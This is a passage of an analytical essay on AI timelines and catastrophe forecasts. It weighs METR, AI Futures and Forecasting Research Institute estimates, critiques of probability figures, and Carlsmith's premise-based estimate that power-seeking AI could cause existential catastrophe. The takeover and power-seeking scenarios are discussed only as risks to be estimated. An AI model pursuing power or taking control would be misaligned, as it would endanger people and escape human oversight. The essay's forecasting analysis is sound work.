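There are also more steps between faster progress at Anthropic and superhuman AI than the forecast dates suggest. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. Many people who forecast later dates for superhuman AI already accept that this automation may come soon. They expect the delay afterwards, when AI has to learn about fields where data are slow to collect, and METR's report doesn't cover that step. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training, probably explains part of the acceleration.

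Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of a superhuman researcher before 2028, and AI can't surpass all the top experts without one. If the overall chance that AI surpasses them in time is 35 per cent, it must do so in half of the cases where a superhuman researcher arrives before 2028. If the overall chance is 65 per cent, it must do so in 93 per cent of those cases, which leaves very little room for the delays Tadepalli describes.

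Unlike Kahn's study of recovery, the AI Futures model includes the main interaction between its parts, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The objection to chained estimates therefore does little to weaken the forecast of automated research. It is a serious problem for the forecast of superintelligence, which depends on an extra step supported by almost no data.

Mowshowitz found the shift to earlier dates reasonable, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected course. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports much later dates. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters, assuming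 artificial general intelligence arrives this century. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But surpassing the top experts at virtually everything is at least as demanding, so the definitions don't explain a gap of some 20 years.

The panel answered in April and May, before METR went to Anthropic, and the institute believes its median expert has underestimated recent progress. Both are reasons to expect the panel's dates to move earlier, though probably not by 20 years. General forecasting skill seems to be of limited help here, because the panel's strong forecasters and the AI Futures authors looked at the same public trends for most of 2026 and still disagreed by decades.

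This weakens the authority of both groups, and the critics' complaint about borrowed authority applies to anyone who quotes either date as a finding. It applies less to the AI Futures forecasters, who publish their code, name the errors that others find, and label their final dates as judgments. But their forecast is harder to score than it seems, because it holds only if nobody deliberately slows the work, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has already called on the whole industry to slow down. If there is even a partial slowdown and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, people could argue for years about whether the forecast failed.

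### The chance of catastrophe

In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. He saw "a reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine added that most people who worry about AI takeover expect such dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Other writers have estimated, as a percentage, the chance that AI will end or permanently cripple civilisation.

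The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized such percentages in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Like Rapoport on nuclear war, they pointed out that there is no record of similar past events. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. Without either, a forecast is a personal judgment expressed as a number. They also argued that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

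A good record on ordinary questions also cannot show who is right about rare disasters. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and strong general forecasters gave 0.38 per cent. If the lower figure is correct, the squared-error score that separated Brodie's two imaginary advisers by 0.09 would separate these two groups by only about 0.0007 per forecast. Detecting so small a difference would require a great many comparable risks, and there is only one.

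Splitting the question into steps is of limited help. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 5 per cent that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied estimates for six premises, including 40 per cent for the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. Lowering each estimate by ten points would give about 1.6 per cent, and raising each by ten points would give nearly 13 per cent. Because he lists his premises, a critic can say which one is wrong, which a single percentage wouldn't allow. But nobody can check any of the six estimates against a record of cases, and Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

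Kahn's defence of rough numbers partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, since a government that does nothing about a possible catastrophe is also assuming something about how likely it is. The two tournament figures can show which decisions depend on the dispute. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk, and count the loss from extinction as 100,000.

| Cost of the policy | Worth adopting if the chance of extinction is above | At 3% | At 0.38% |
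|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| 100 | 1% | Adopt | Reject |
| 1,000 | 10% | Reject | Reject |

A measure that imposes little burden, perhaps a duty to report dangerous incidents, is justified on either figure. A more burdensome one, such as a long halt to AI development, may be unjustified on both, or its justification may depend entirely on which group one believes. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that these probabilities can't justify burdensome restrictions on their own, but they still help to identify which policies depend on settling that dispute. The table also assumes that officials know how much of the risk a policy would remove. For most proposals, including a halt that only some countries observe, the assumed reduction of a tenth is at least as uncertain as the 3 per cent.
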